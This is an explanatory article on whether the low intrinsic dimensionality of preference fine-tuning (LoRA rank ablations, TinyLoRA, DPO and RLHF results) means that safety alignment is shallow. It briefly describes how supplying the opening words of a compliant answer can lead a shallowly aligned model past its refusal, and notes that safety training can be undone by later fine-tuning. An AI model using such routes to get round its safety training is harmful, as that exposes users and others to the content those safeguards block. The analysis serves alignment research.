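# What the low intrinsic dimensionality of preference fine-tuning reveals about the depth of alignment

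## Preference fine-tuning, low-rank updates and the meanings of depth

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training an AI assistant. A language model first learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its developers then train it on judgements of which of two responses is better, which makes it more helpful, less harmful, or otherwise closer to what they want. Much of what the field calls "alignment" happens at this stage. Surprisingly little of the model has to change. Developers can freeze its billions of weights, the numbers set during pretraining, train a small add-on called an adapter, and often get about the same result as if they had retrained everything.

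*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compares full and adapter-based preference training on PaLM 2 S, a Google language model. Before this training, the model gave harmless responses to 75.5% of prompts meant to provoke it, as judged by a larger model. Training all the weights raised the figure to 96.6%, and training only the smallest adapter tested, well under 0.1% of the model's parameters, raised it to 98.2%. The same adapter did less well on helpfulness. Judges preferred its responses 57.9% of the time, compared with 63.0% for full training, where 50% would mean no gain.

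Some researchers take results like these as bad news. They reason that if such a small change makes a model safe, its safety must be shallow and easy to remove. Others see efficient training, in which the model could already behave well and a small update was enough to select that behaviour. Both inferences depend on what "small" and "deep" mean, and each word has several technical meanings.

### From text prediction to preferences

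A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, since text on the internet does both. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard sequence of training after this. Developers first use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses token by token. They then train a reward model on human comparisons, and finally optimize the language model against that reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

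The reward model is itself a network, often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. People see two responses and choose one. Call the preferred response y_w and the rejected one y_l. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the choice to the difference in reward:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

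Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty with strength β grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

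Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The penalized objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here π(y | x) means the probability that a model gives response y to prompt x, π_ref is the reference model, and Z(x) rescales the total to one. Solve this for r, substitute it into the Bradley–Terry formula, and Z(x) cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

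L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

E is the average over the preference data, and π_θ is the model in training, with weights θ. Each logarithm measures how much more likely a response is under π_θ than under the reference model. The loss falls when the logarithm for the preferred response increases relative to the one for the rejected response.

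The gain is measured relative to the reference model, so the loss can fall while the model still favours the rejected response. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response a hundred times as likely as the preferred one, and training reduces that to ten times. With β at 0.1, the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.58. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods pursue the same objective only if the reference model is not too strongly biased against the responses people prefer.

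The exact solution reweights what the reference model would have produced, but this doesn't prove that preference training can only select among existing behaviours. A language model gives some probability, however small, to practically every string of text, and the exponential weight has no upper bound, so the formula permits very large changes in behaviour. The penalty also doesn't limit the rank of the weight update, because it restricts the model's outputs and leaves the weights free to move in any number of directions.

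### What makes an update low-rank

Most of a model's weights are in matrices. A weight matrix W turns one list of numbers, the network's internal state at some point, into another. Fine-tuning replaces W with W′, and the update is the difference, ΔW = W′ − W. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which it acts. A rank-1 update is one column times one row. It measures how much of the row's pattern is present in the input and adds a proportional amount of the column's pattern to the output.

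Singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into pieces of this kind:

ΔW = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each v is an input direction and each u is an output direction. All have length one, the v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. The singular values s₁, s₂, … give the size of each piece, largest first. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. This count can mislead because a matrix may have full rank even when its first few pieces account for nearly all of its size.

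Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, builds the restriction in from the start. In the method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, the original matrix stays frozen and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer picks the rank r, and the constant α sets the scale of the update. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

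Full fine-tuning can change all 16.8 million entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. A rank-1 adapter for that matrix has one column and one row of 4,096 numbers each, or 8,192 in total, which is about 0.05% of the entries. A rank-16 adapter has 131,072, still under 1%. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, puts a rank-1 adapter for the whole of Llama-3.1-8B at about 3 million parameters, compared with the model's 8 billion. That is a tiny share of the model, though 3 million is not a small number. "Rank 1" also describes the change to each matrix separately. Dozens of layers, each with its own adapter and with non-linear steps between them, can together produce a change in behaviour that no single direction would describe.

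Adapters show that a low-rank update is enough, but they cannot show that unrestricted training would have produced one. Intrinsic dimension has the same limitation. It is the smallest number of trainable coordinates, mapped at random into the full weight space, that reaches a set share of the performance of full fine-tuning.

Whether a low-rank update is enough depends on the task and also on what the base model already knows. Hu and colleagues trained adapters on GPT-3 to turn questions into database queries, and rank 1 scored 73.4% against 73.5% for rank 64. They did not expect such a low rank to work everywhere, because if the new task were in a different language from the pretraining text, retraining the whole model could certainly beat a small adapter.

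### Five meanings of "deep"

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) define depth by position in the response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they call alignment shallow when training has changed the model's probabilities mainly over its first few output tokens, enough to start a refusal. If an attacker supplies the opening words of a compliant answer, such a model tends to continue it, whereas a deeply aligned model would return to refusing. A change to the early tokens is not necessarily fragile, however. *ShallowDefend* (2026) takes the pattern as known and builds a defence that deliberately intervenes at only a few early positions, replacing the stock refusal with an explicit decision about the request.

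*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for the pattern. A token position contributes to the training signal only to the extent that the choice of token there changes the response's expected harm given the tokens so far. If the first ten tokens settle whether the response is harmful, every later position contributes exactly zero. However, the further conclusion that later positions stay near the base model depends on treating each position as if it had its own parameters. A transformer, the standard language model architecture, uses the same weights at every position, so training at the third token can change what the model does at the three-hundredth.

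**Depth in the network** concerns which layers a change affects. The rank of an update does not determine whether it changes one layer or all of them. Sidahmed and colleagues attached adapters to every attention projection matrix in the model, so even their rank-1 update changed every layer. A model's internal state can also diverge from its output. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes tests that read the internal state partway through harmful responses, at a re-inserted marker of the kind that normally opens the assistant's turn. The further the response had gone, the more clearly the internal state reflected the harm.

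**Durability** is how well a behaviour survives later training. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe alignment as often fragile in this respect and note rival explanations, one based on the geometry of gradients and one on shifts in the output distribution. Durability is distinct from whether someone can subtract the update. With LoRA, subtraction is trivial because removing BA restores the original model, but anyone with the weights from before and after training can also undo a full-rank update.

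**Breadth** is how far a behaviour extends to situations unlike those in training. Millière (2025) discusses something close to this in *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment*, arguing that current methods reinforce "shallow behavioral dispositions" with no further capacity behind them, so an attacker can exploit conflicts between the norms of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A disposition could be narrow in this way and still be very hard to train out.

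Training may give a model a new ability or make it more likely to use one it already had. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) draws on studies of reasoning to argue that reinforcement learning generally does the second. It applies this view to safety training, which it describes as raising the probability of refusals the model could already produce without removing its ability to write harmful content.

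### Two readings of a small update

On the shallowness reading, a low-dimensional update means that alignment is thin and easy to remove. The base model holds a large store of knowledge and habits, including bad ones. The argument goes that a change confined to a few directions cannot have reworked much of that store, so it must have altered the presentation, and that such a small change is easy to overwrite. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) express this view in the subtitle of *D-STEER*, which says that preference techniques "learn to behave, not to believe". They treat DPO as adding a steering vector, which pushes the network's internal state in one direction. The superficial alignment hypothesis similarly holds that alignment mainly teaches a model which style or format to use.

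The targeting reading also assumes that the model already has the relevant abilities, but it draws a more optimistic conclusion. Rafailov and colleagues describe the aim of preference training as *selection* from what a model knows and can do. Their example is a coding assistant, which should understand common programming mistakes but write the rarer, high-quality code that is also in its training data. This doesn't require rebuilding the model's grasp of programming. A small update can change behavior substantially, and its size doesn't show how hard the change is to undo.

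Hu and colleagues report a measurement that fits this reading. In one layer of GPT-3, they compared a rank-4 update with the original matrix along the same directions. The update had a size of 6.91 and the original 0.32, a roughly twentyfold amplification. Along random directions, the original would have had a size of 0.02. They suggest that adaptation boosts features that pretraining had "learned but not emphasized". The evidence is suggestive at best. Their tasks were supervised and involved no human preferences. The whole original matrix also had a size of about 62, so it is unclear whether amplifying such a faint component twentyfold selects an existing feature or comes close to creating a new one.

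The two readings make different predictions, though not on every meaning of depth:

| Meaning of depth | Shallowness reading | Targeting reading |
|---|---|---|
| In the response | Change in the opening tokens, then a return to the base model | Change wherever the model faces a relevant choice, early or late |
| In the network | Change in a few places, leaving most internal processing as it was | A small change at points that control existing processing, with effects throughout |
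| Durability | A little later training brings the old behaviour back | Depends on whether later training pushes against the selected behaviour |
| Breadth | Failure on prompts unlike the training prompts | Reach as wide as that of the ability or disposition selected |
| Creation or selection | Selection, mostly of style and format | Selection, including abilities and dispositions of substance |

On both readings, preference training should mainly select among abilities the model already has, so evidence that it creates few new ones cannot decide between them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* uses selection as its reason to expect narrow safety, but this follows only if the thing selected was itself narrow, such as a stock refusal rather than a general disposition to avoid harm. Durability and breadth are better tests. A rank-1 adapter whose effects outlasted heavy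 further training, or extended to situations far from its training data, would count against the shallowness reading. The targeting reading would be weakened if small updates regularly produced good behaviour only on familiar prompts, in models shown to have the broader disposition available.

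## Experiments that train only a few random directions

With LoRA, training chooses which directions in each weight matrix to use. A more restrictive experiment picks the directions at random, so training decides only how far to move along each one. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduced this experiment and the term "intrinsic dimension", using small networks that classified images or played simple games. Other researchers later applied the method to language models.

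### The method

The whole procedure rests on one equation:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the list of all D starting weights, and P is a table of random numbers with D rows and d columns. The experimenter draws P once and freezes it along with θ₀, so training changes only z, a list of d numbers. Because z starts at zero, the network starts at exactly θ₀. Raising the first number in z shifts every weight at once, in proportions fixed by the first column of P.

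The experimenter trains with a small d, notes the score, and repeats with a larger d until the score reaches 90% of what ordinary training achieves. The smallest d that reaches this threshold is the intrinsic dimension, often written d₉₀. Li and colleagues also tried requiring the full score, but the results were too erratic to be useful. The measured dimension could be nearly as high as D when the fully trained network was very well tuned, or drop sharply when the restriction happened to improve the score slightly.

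The paper explains the idea with a toy problem. There are 1,000 numbers to set. The first hundred must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10, which makes ten constraints. Any correct answer can be changed along 990 independent directions and still be correct. Training along d random directions first solves the problem at d = 10.

For real networks they had to find the figure by experiment:

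| Task | Weights in the network | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a simulated pole | 562 | 4 |
| Recognising handwritten digits (convolutional network) | 44,426 | 290 |
| Recognising handwritten digits (fully connected network) | 199,210 | 750 |
| Playing Atari Pong from the screen image | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| Memorising random labels for 50,000 digits | 959,610 | 190,000 |

Every network in the table started from random weights and was useless before training. An untrained digit classifier is right about 10% of the time, and adjusting 750 numbers took it most of the way to full accuracy. Training can therefore have a low intrinsic dimension and still change a network's behaviour almost completely, which weakens the case for treating low dimension as evidence that alignment is shallow.

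Random labels raise the intrinsic dimension because they have no pattern, so the network must store them more or less one by one, using 3.8 trained numbers per label. The size of the network mattered much less. Across 20 fully connected digit classifiers, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 and the intrinsic dimension by a factor of only 1.33, so the extra weights mostly enlarged the set of weight settings that solve the task.

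### Why a few random directions can be enough

The toy problem's argument generalizes. If s is the number of independent directions in which one can move from one good solution to another, the intrinsic dimension is D − s, which is the number of constraints a good solution must satisfy. In three-dimensional space, lying on an endless wall is one constraint, so a random line will hit the wall. Lying on an endless thin wire is two constraints, so a random line will miss the wire but a random plane will hit it.

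Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, proved this for flat solution sets. A random d-dimensional slice meets such a set with probability zero when d is below D − s, and with probability one otherwise. The good solutions of a real network don't form a flat, infinite set, though. Under the paper's strict definition, any bounded solution set has an intrinsic dimension equal to the total number of weights, because some random slices will always miss it. A usable measurement has to accept near-solutions and require success on only most draws of P, so the result depends on how much tolerance the experimenter allows.

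It also depends on the starting point. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, showed that what matters is how large the set of good solutions looks from where training begins. Their analogy is someone looking up at the night sky in a random direction, who is more likely to see the moon the closer they are to it. For a bowl-shaped loss they derived an approximate upper limit on the number of random directions needed, which one can write as:

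d ≲ Σᵢ R² / (R² + rᵢ²)

R is the distance from the start to the bottom of the bowl, and rᵢ is how far one can go from the bottom in direction i before the loss becomes unacceptable. A direction adds about one to the sum if rᵢ is much smaller than R, and almost nothing if rᵢ is much larger. Suppose there are 1,000 directions, ten with rᵢ = 0.1 and the rest with rᵢ = 100. The limit is then about 10 when R is 1, about 20 when R is 10, and about 505 when R is 100.

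Consistent with this, small image classifiers in their experiments needed fewer random directions to reach high accuracy when they received a few steps of ordinary training before the restriction began. The route to the solution also matters. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) derived a formula in which two problems with the same curvature and distance can need different numbers of random directions, depending on whether the route runs along narrow or wide directions. They say they are not claiming that every large network can be trained by adjusting only a few thousand numbers.

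A low intrinsic dimension therefore means that there are many good solutions around the starting point. The model may already be close to doing the task well, or the task may be easy enough that many settings of the weights satisfy it. The measurement doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show how much the model's behavior changed or how far the weights moved, since training can make even a single number in z large.

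The geometry also doesn't suggest that the result is easy to remove. If good solutions impose few constraints, most changes to the weights leave those solutions intact. In the toy problem, only about a tenth of a random step's length lies in the directions that matter. But later training isn't random, and training towards an opposing goal would move the weights straight along those directions. Separate experiments are needed to measure how long a behaviour lasts under such training.

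### Pretrained language models

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to language models by setting θ₀ to the pretrained weights. It first tested BERT and RoBERTa, two families of models that predict missing words, on two yes-or-no tasks. MRPC, which has about 3,700 training examples, asks whether two sentences are paraphrases. QQP is the same kind of task for pairs of questions, with 363,000 examples.

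The random map was a practical obstacle. For RoBERTa-Large, storing P as an ordinary table with d = 1,000 would have taken 1.42 terabytes. They used the Fastfood transform instead, which imitates a random matrix by combining a few components that are cheap to store. They also tried a "structure-aware" variant, which gives each layer i its own trainable scale λᵢ:

θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + λᵢ(Pz)ᵢ

With m layers, m of the d trainable numbers are these scales, and the other d − m make up z. Training can then concentrate the change in the layers where it helps most.

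For RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, d₉₀ was 322 with the plain method and 207 with the structure-aware one. The often-quoted figure of about 200 parameters comes from the 207 result. On QQP, d₉₀ was 774 with either method. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 on MRPC and 8,030 on QQP with the structure-aware method. Aghajanyan and colleagues think the true minimum is probably much lower, since random directions are a crude way to find it.

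The 90% threshold makes these figures look more impressive than they are. If full training reaches 85% accuracy, the threshold is 76.5%. But if two-thirds of the right answers in a task are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" already scores 67%, so reaching the threshold takes only about half the improvement that full training provides.

Their findings about pretraining are more informative about depth. They pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured d₉₀ on six tasks every 10,000 steps, up to 200,000. d₉₀ fell steadily, although the model never saw those tasks during pretraining, and harder tasks had higher values throughout. In a separate comparison of existing models, d₉₀ on MRPC tended to fall as models got larger. That finding is weaker because the models differed in training as well as size.

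Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret pretraining as a form of compression, in which a better base model needs a shorter description of each new task. In the moon analogy, pretraining similarly brings the model closer to good solutions for many tasks at once. On either account, the low intrinsic dimension is largely a property of the base model. It supports the idea, common to the shallowness and targeting readings, that fine-tuning draws on what pretraining supplied.

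*Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (Schioppa, 2024) measured intrinsic dimension for both classification, where a model only picks a label, and text generation, which is what an assistant does. The method increases d during a single training run whenever progress stalls. For RoBERTa on a three-way classification task, the intrinsic dimension was 8,192. For BART, another pretrained model, on writing one-sentence summaries of news articles, it was between 17 and 34 million when summaries were scored by how many single words matched a reference summary. When they were scored by matching pairs of words, it was about 134 million, the size of the whole model. An earlier study of text generation could not have found values this high because memory limits kept it from testing d above 500,000.

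This result comes from one model on one writing task, and Schioppa leaves a fuller study to others. Still, it rules out the claim that fine-tuning a language model always has a low intrinsic dimension. The implications for preferences are less clear, because a score for matching a reference rewards particular wording, while people would like many different summaries equally well. Preferences are therefore a looser target, which by the geometric argument should need fewer dimensions.

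### Training with thirteen parameters

The most striking recent result comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which shrinks an adapter far below the millions of parameters that even rank-1 LoRA needs. Its update to each weight matrix is:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of the pretrained matrix W, keeping only the r largest singular values and their vectors. Morris and colleagues set r to 2 in their main experiments. Each P is a fixed random r × r matrix, and training adjusts only the u numbers v₁ to v_u. If all the pretrained matrices share the same v's, which is optional, the whole model has only u trainable numbers, and u can be one.

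Unlike the original experiment, TinyLoRA randomly combines only the directions along which the pretrained matrix already acts most strongly. Its parameter count is therefore not an intrinsic dimension in the strict sense, and fully random directions might require many more parameters. A single number in v can alter every layer of the network.

Morris and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a dataset of mathematics word problems. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The model reached 91% accuracy with 13 trained parameters, which take up 26 bytes, and 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with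 120. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how little a model must absorb when it learns from a reward.

The paper gives two scores for the model before training, so it is unclear how much of an improvement the 91% represents. The text gives 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. The main results table gives 88.2%, which makes the gain about 3 points, and by that score supervised fine-tuning with 13 parameters made the model worse. The 76% could be a slip, since the table gives exactly 76.0% for the 3B model. But the table takes its untrained scores from an earlier paper, and there are signs that Morris and colleagues' own runs started lower. They describe the 3B model as training up to 70%, an improvement of over 10 points, although the table has it at 76.0% before any training. Different prompts or scoring rules could explain this. If so, some of the 15 points may come from the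 model learning to format its answers the way the scoring requires.

In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues trained on harder problems, which leave more room for improvement, and averaged scores over six mathematics benchmarks. The same 7B model scored 40.3% untrained, 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% with full fine-tuning. Training 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 produced 87%. The untrained and fully trained scores again come from the earlier paper, so the comparison is not exact, but only a large discrepancy would remove the effect.

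As in the older classification results, larger models in the Qwen2.5 family needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of peak performance. Qwen models also needed roughly a tenth as many parameters as Meta's Llama models to reach the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. The parameter count therefore shouldn't be treated as a property of the task alone, since it probably also depends on what the model had already learned.

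The paper offers the theory that training only 13 numbers could improve a model's mathematics because the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change, for example towards longer answers with more working. The experiment doesn't test this. A change in style that raises the average score on hard problems from 40% to 50% would still be substantial.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, provide indirect support for the geometric argument. They carried out 2,098 training runs on ten models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, also on mathematics. Because they trained so few parameters, they could do without gradients, the slope information that normally guides training. They tried values of v, scored each by the share of problems the model solved, and used a statistical model to pick the next values to try. With up to four trained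 parameters, this matched or beat GRPO. In one comparison on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the search passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 generated answers on average, while GRPO used 101,000. For a search without gradients to find good settings this quickly, they must be fairly common near the starting point.

Such small adapters also work outside mathematics. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also tested them on programming, general knowledge and turning questions into database queries. They first trained an ordinary LoRA adapter with reinforcement learning, then trained a TinyLoRA version to imitate it, token by token, on text the TinyLoRA version had written. The small version kept 84–97% of the larger one's performance. On mathematics, this method gave about 10% higher training rewards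 than applying reinforcement learning to TinyLoRA directly. Direct training can therefore miss small updates that work, so an experiment of this kind gives only an upper limit on how many parameters a task needs.

### From mathematics to preferences

The evidence for very low intrinsic dimension comes from classification and from problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics. Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of intrinsic dimension under DPO or RLHF. The "low intrinsic dimensionality of preference fine-tuning" is therefore an inference from the experiments above and from the success of low-rank adapters.

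The inference is reasonable because preference training also starts from a capable model and uses a judgement on the whole response instead of a text to copy. But preference data may impose more constraints than a mathematics reward, which only requires a correct answer. It may require a model to refuse some requests and help with others that look similar, to admit uncertainty, and to keep a suitable tone, all across an open-ended range of subjects. The main TinyLoRA experiments also began with a model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, so they measured what it takes to improve an existing assistant at mathematics rather than to create an assistant.

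The definition would also need care, because a model can reach 90% of the full-training score, the usual test, with much less than 90% of the improvement. Sidahmed and colleagues report helpfulness scores of 63.0% for full training and 57.9% for the smallest adapter. The adapter would pass the test, since 90% of 63.0% is 56.7%. But measured from the no-gain level of 50%, it achieved only about 61% of the improvement.

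A direct experiment would be to freeze an SFT model, draw a random projection P, train only the d-dimensional vector z with DPO, and raise d until the win rate came close enough to that of full training. The most useful comparison would be a second run on the same response pairs with the "preferred" labels assigned at random, scored on how many of those labels the model reproduced. In the digit experiments, random labels raised the intrinsic dimension from 750 to 190,000. A similar gap here would mean that human preferences follow patterns that the base model makes easy to express. If the two dimensions were close, the low dimension would be little evidence about preferences in particular.

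## Experiments that vary the LoRA rank in preference fine-tuning

Without a direct measurement of intrinsic dimension under preference training, the closest substitute is a rank ablation. Researchers train the same model on the same data with LoRA adapters of different ranks and compare the results with full fine-tuning. If rank 1 matches full fine-tuning, one direction of change per weight matrix is enough to reach that score. If scores rise with rank, the task may need more directions, but a low-rank run can also fail because of badly chosen training settings, so failures are harder to interpret than successes.

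### What a fair comparison must control

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, matters most. Thinking Machines searched for the best rate on 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that LoRA's was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. For runs of under about 100 steps, the ratio was closer to 15. Using the same rate for both methods will therefore make at least one of them perform worse than it could.

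Comparing one rank with another is easier, as long as the adapter uses the standard scaling. The update (α/r)BA is an average of r rank-1 pieces, multiplied by α:

(α/r)BA = α · (b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + b_r a_rᵀ) / r

Each piece baᵀ is the product of a column b of B and a row aᵀ of A. All the pieces start from the same random distribution, so the first training step changes each of them by the same amount on average. Adding more pieces doesn't change their expected average, so adapters of every rank start learning at the same speed. The early learning curves at Thinking Machines were so similar across ranks that the researchers worried a bug was making their code ignore the rank. The best learning rate differed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512.

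This protection disappears if α grows with the rank. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) varies the rank when fine-tuning an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. After training on 750 preference examples, accuracy was 67.6% at rank 4, 68.7% at rank 16 and only 63.8% at rank 64. The paper's explanation is that 750 examples cannot constrain so many parameters. But α was always three times the rank, with the other settings fixed, so by the argument above, the first steps at rank 64 would have been about sixteen times as large as at rank 4. These larger steps could have lowered the accuracy instead. Each figure also comes from a single run.

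A LoRA adapter's performance also depends on which matrices it is applied to. A transformer layer has attention matrices, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately and usually has more parameters. Thinking Machines found that attention-only adapters of rank 256 did worse than MLP-only adapters of rank 128, though both had about 250 million parameters. Adding attention adapters to the MLP ones didn't help further. An attention-only adapter may therefore do badly because it is applied to the wrong matrices, and raising its rank won't necessarily help.

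Dataset size and model size are the remaining controls. A large dataset may contain more than a small adapter can learn, and a small model may need a larger change than a large one. Very small models may also gain too little from preference training for a rank ablation to be informative. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found that DPO improved only marginally on strong SFT in a model about the size of GPT-2.

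### The test on PaLM 2

Sidahmed and colleagues ran the most direct test, varying the rank in both stages of RLHF. In the reinforcement learning stage they used one fixed reward model per dataset, so every run pursued the same target. These are the results for PaLM 2 S, in per cent:

| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | Message summaries | Interface control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
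| SFT only | 75.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 77.7 |
| Rank 1 | 98.2 | 57.9 | 85.0 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| Rank 4 | 96.7 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 73.9 | 84.5 |
| Rank 8 | 97.7 | 58.3 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 85.4 |
| Rank 16 | 96.4 | 61.3 | 86.5 | 75.5 | 86.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 96.6 | 63.0 | 87.0 | 73.2 | 81.6 |

The harmlessness column gives the share of harmless responses, and the interface column gives the share of correct actions when operating Android apps. The other three columns give win rates against a baseline. A larger model, PaLM 2 L, did all the judging.

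In discussing these results, Sidahmed and colleagues write that performance improves as the rank rises, but in the table's caption they report no significant variation with rank. Each description fits some of the columns. Interface control improves with every increase in rank, while harmlessness is highest at rank 1. Helpfulness tends to rise with rank but is lower at rank 8 than at rank 4. The table has no error bars, and differences of a point or two may well be noise.

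The tasks differ more clearly in how much of the improvement from full training rank 1 achieved. Rank 1 achieved all of the improvement on harmlessness, nearly all on message summaries and about 95% on Reddit summaries, but only about 61% on helpfulness and none on interface control.

The interface result suggests that rank 1 was too small, but the way it was trained could also explain the result. Ranks 4 to 16 beat full fine-tuning by 3 to 5 points, and on the smaller PaLM 2 XS, rank 16 reached 69.4% against 52.4% for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can produce any update that an adapter can, so something about its training must have held it back, and the same could be true of rank 1. Sidahmed and colleagues report no separate learning-rate search for each rank in reinforcement learning. They did search when training their helpfulness reward models, and the best rate varied tenfold between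 ranks.

#### Is harmlessness easier than helpfulness?

The table may mean that refusing needs less capacity than helping. The harmlessness judge assessed only whether a response was harmful, so a refusal would normally pass, and much the same refusal works for many dangerous requests. The helpfulness judge predicted which of two answers Reddit readers would upvote, on questions from 18 forums about subjects such as baking, law and physics, so no stock response would do well.

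The results for the smallest model, PaLM 2 XXS, give this reading some support. With either rank-16 LoRA or full fine-tuning, 96.6% of its responses were harmless, but it won only about 6% of its helpfulness comparisons. A model can evidently score near the top of this harmlessness test while being a poor assistant.

That also makes harmlessness a weak test of rank. Every trained PaLM 2 S model scored between 96.4% and 98.2%, close to the maximum, and the judge agreed with human raters only 90.7% of the time on a sample of 50 responses. The helpfulness dataset was also about nine times the size of the harmlessness one, which could explain some of the difference. Rank 1 handled summarising well, as well as refusal, perhaps because summarising is one task with fairly consistent standards, while the helpfulness questions covered many subjects.

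The required rank also depends on the model. On Reddit summaries, rank 16 achieved almost all of the full improvement in PaLM 2 S but only about half of it in the smaller PaLM 2 XXS. This agrees with the earlier finding that larger models need fewer trained parameters.

In a separate test, Google's Gemini Pro answered questions about images. Full fine-tuning improved its accuracy by 5.5 points over SFT, while LoRA adapters of rank 1, 8 and 32 improved it by 3.0, 2.5 and 3.9 points. Raising the rank from 1 to 32 therefore made little difference. The adapters were applied only to attention matrices, which may have limited the gains more than their rank did.

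#### Reward models

The reward models depended even less on rank:

| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | Interface control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 77.2 | 90.8 |
| Rank 4 | 78.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 91.2 |
| Rank 8 | 79.1 | 81.6 | 77.3 | 92.0 |
| Rank 16 | 75.0 | 81.3 | 77.0 | 92.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 76.6 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 93.1 |

The first three columns show how often the reward model scored the preferred response above the rejected one, where guessing would give 50%. The last column shows how often it classified an action correctly. Rank 1 was never more than 2.3 points below full fine-tuning, and rank 16 did worse than rank 4 in three of the four columns.

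With only a small adapter, a pretrained model can therefore learn to recognise preferred responses about as well as it does with full training. This suggests that pretraining already supplies most of what the model needs to tell the responses apart, which is an assumption of both the shallowness and the targeting readings. On helpfulness, however, rank 1 came much closer to full training at recognising better responses than at producing them.

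### Studies that kept the rank fixed

Two other studies come up in discussions of low-rank alignment, but neither compares ranks. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) trained Meta's LLaMA 7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. They put rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices. Other language models judged the responses against those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate was 37.0% after SFT and 47.5% after PPO with LoRA. A publicly released model trained by another team with full PPO scored 46.7%.

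The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites this kind of result as evidence that LoRA can match or slightly outperform full fine-tuning in RLHF. "Slightly outperform" is too strong, because Sun and colleagues lacked the hardware to run full fine-tuning themselves, and the released model they used for comparison had trained for the equivalent of 40 of their steps, while their own had trained for 100.

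The scaling constant α also mattered. Reducing it from 64 to 1, the default in the LoRA code, lowered the win rate by about 6 points, more than half of the improvement over SFT. Someone who had kept the default might have concluded that rank 8 was too low.

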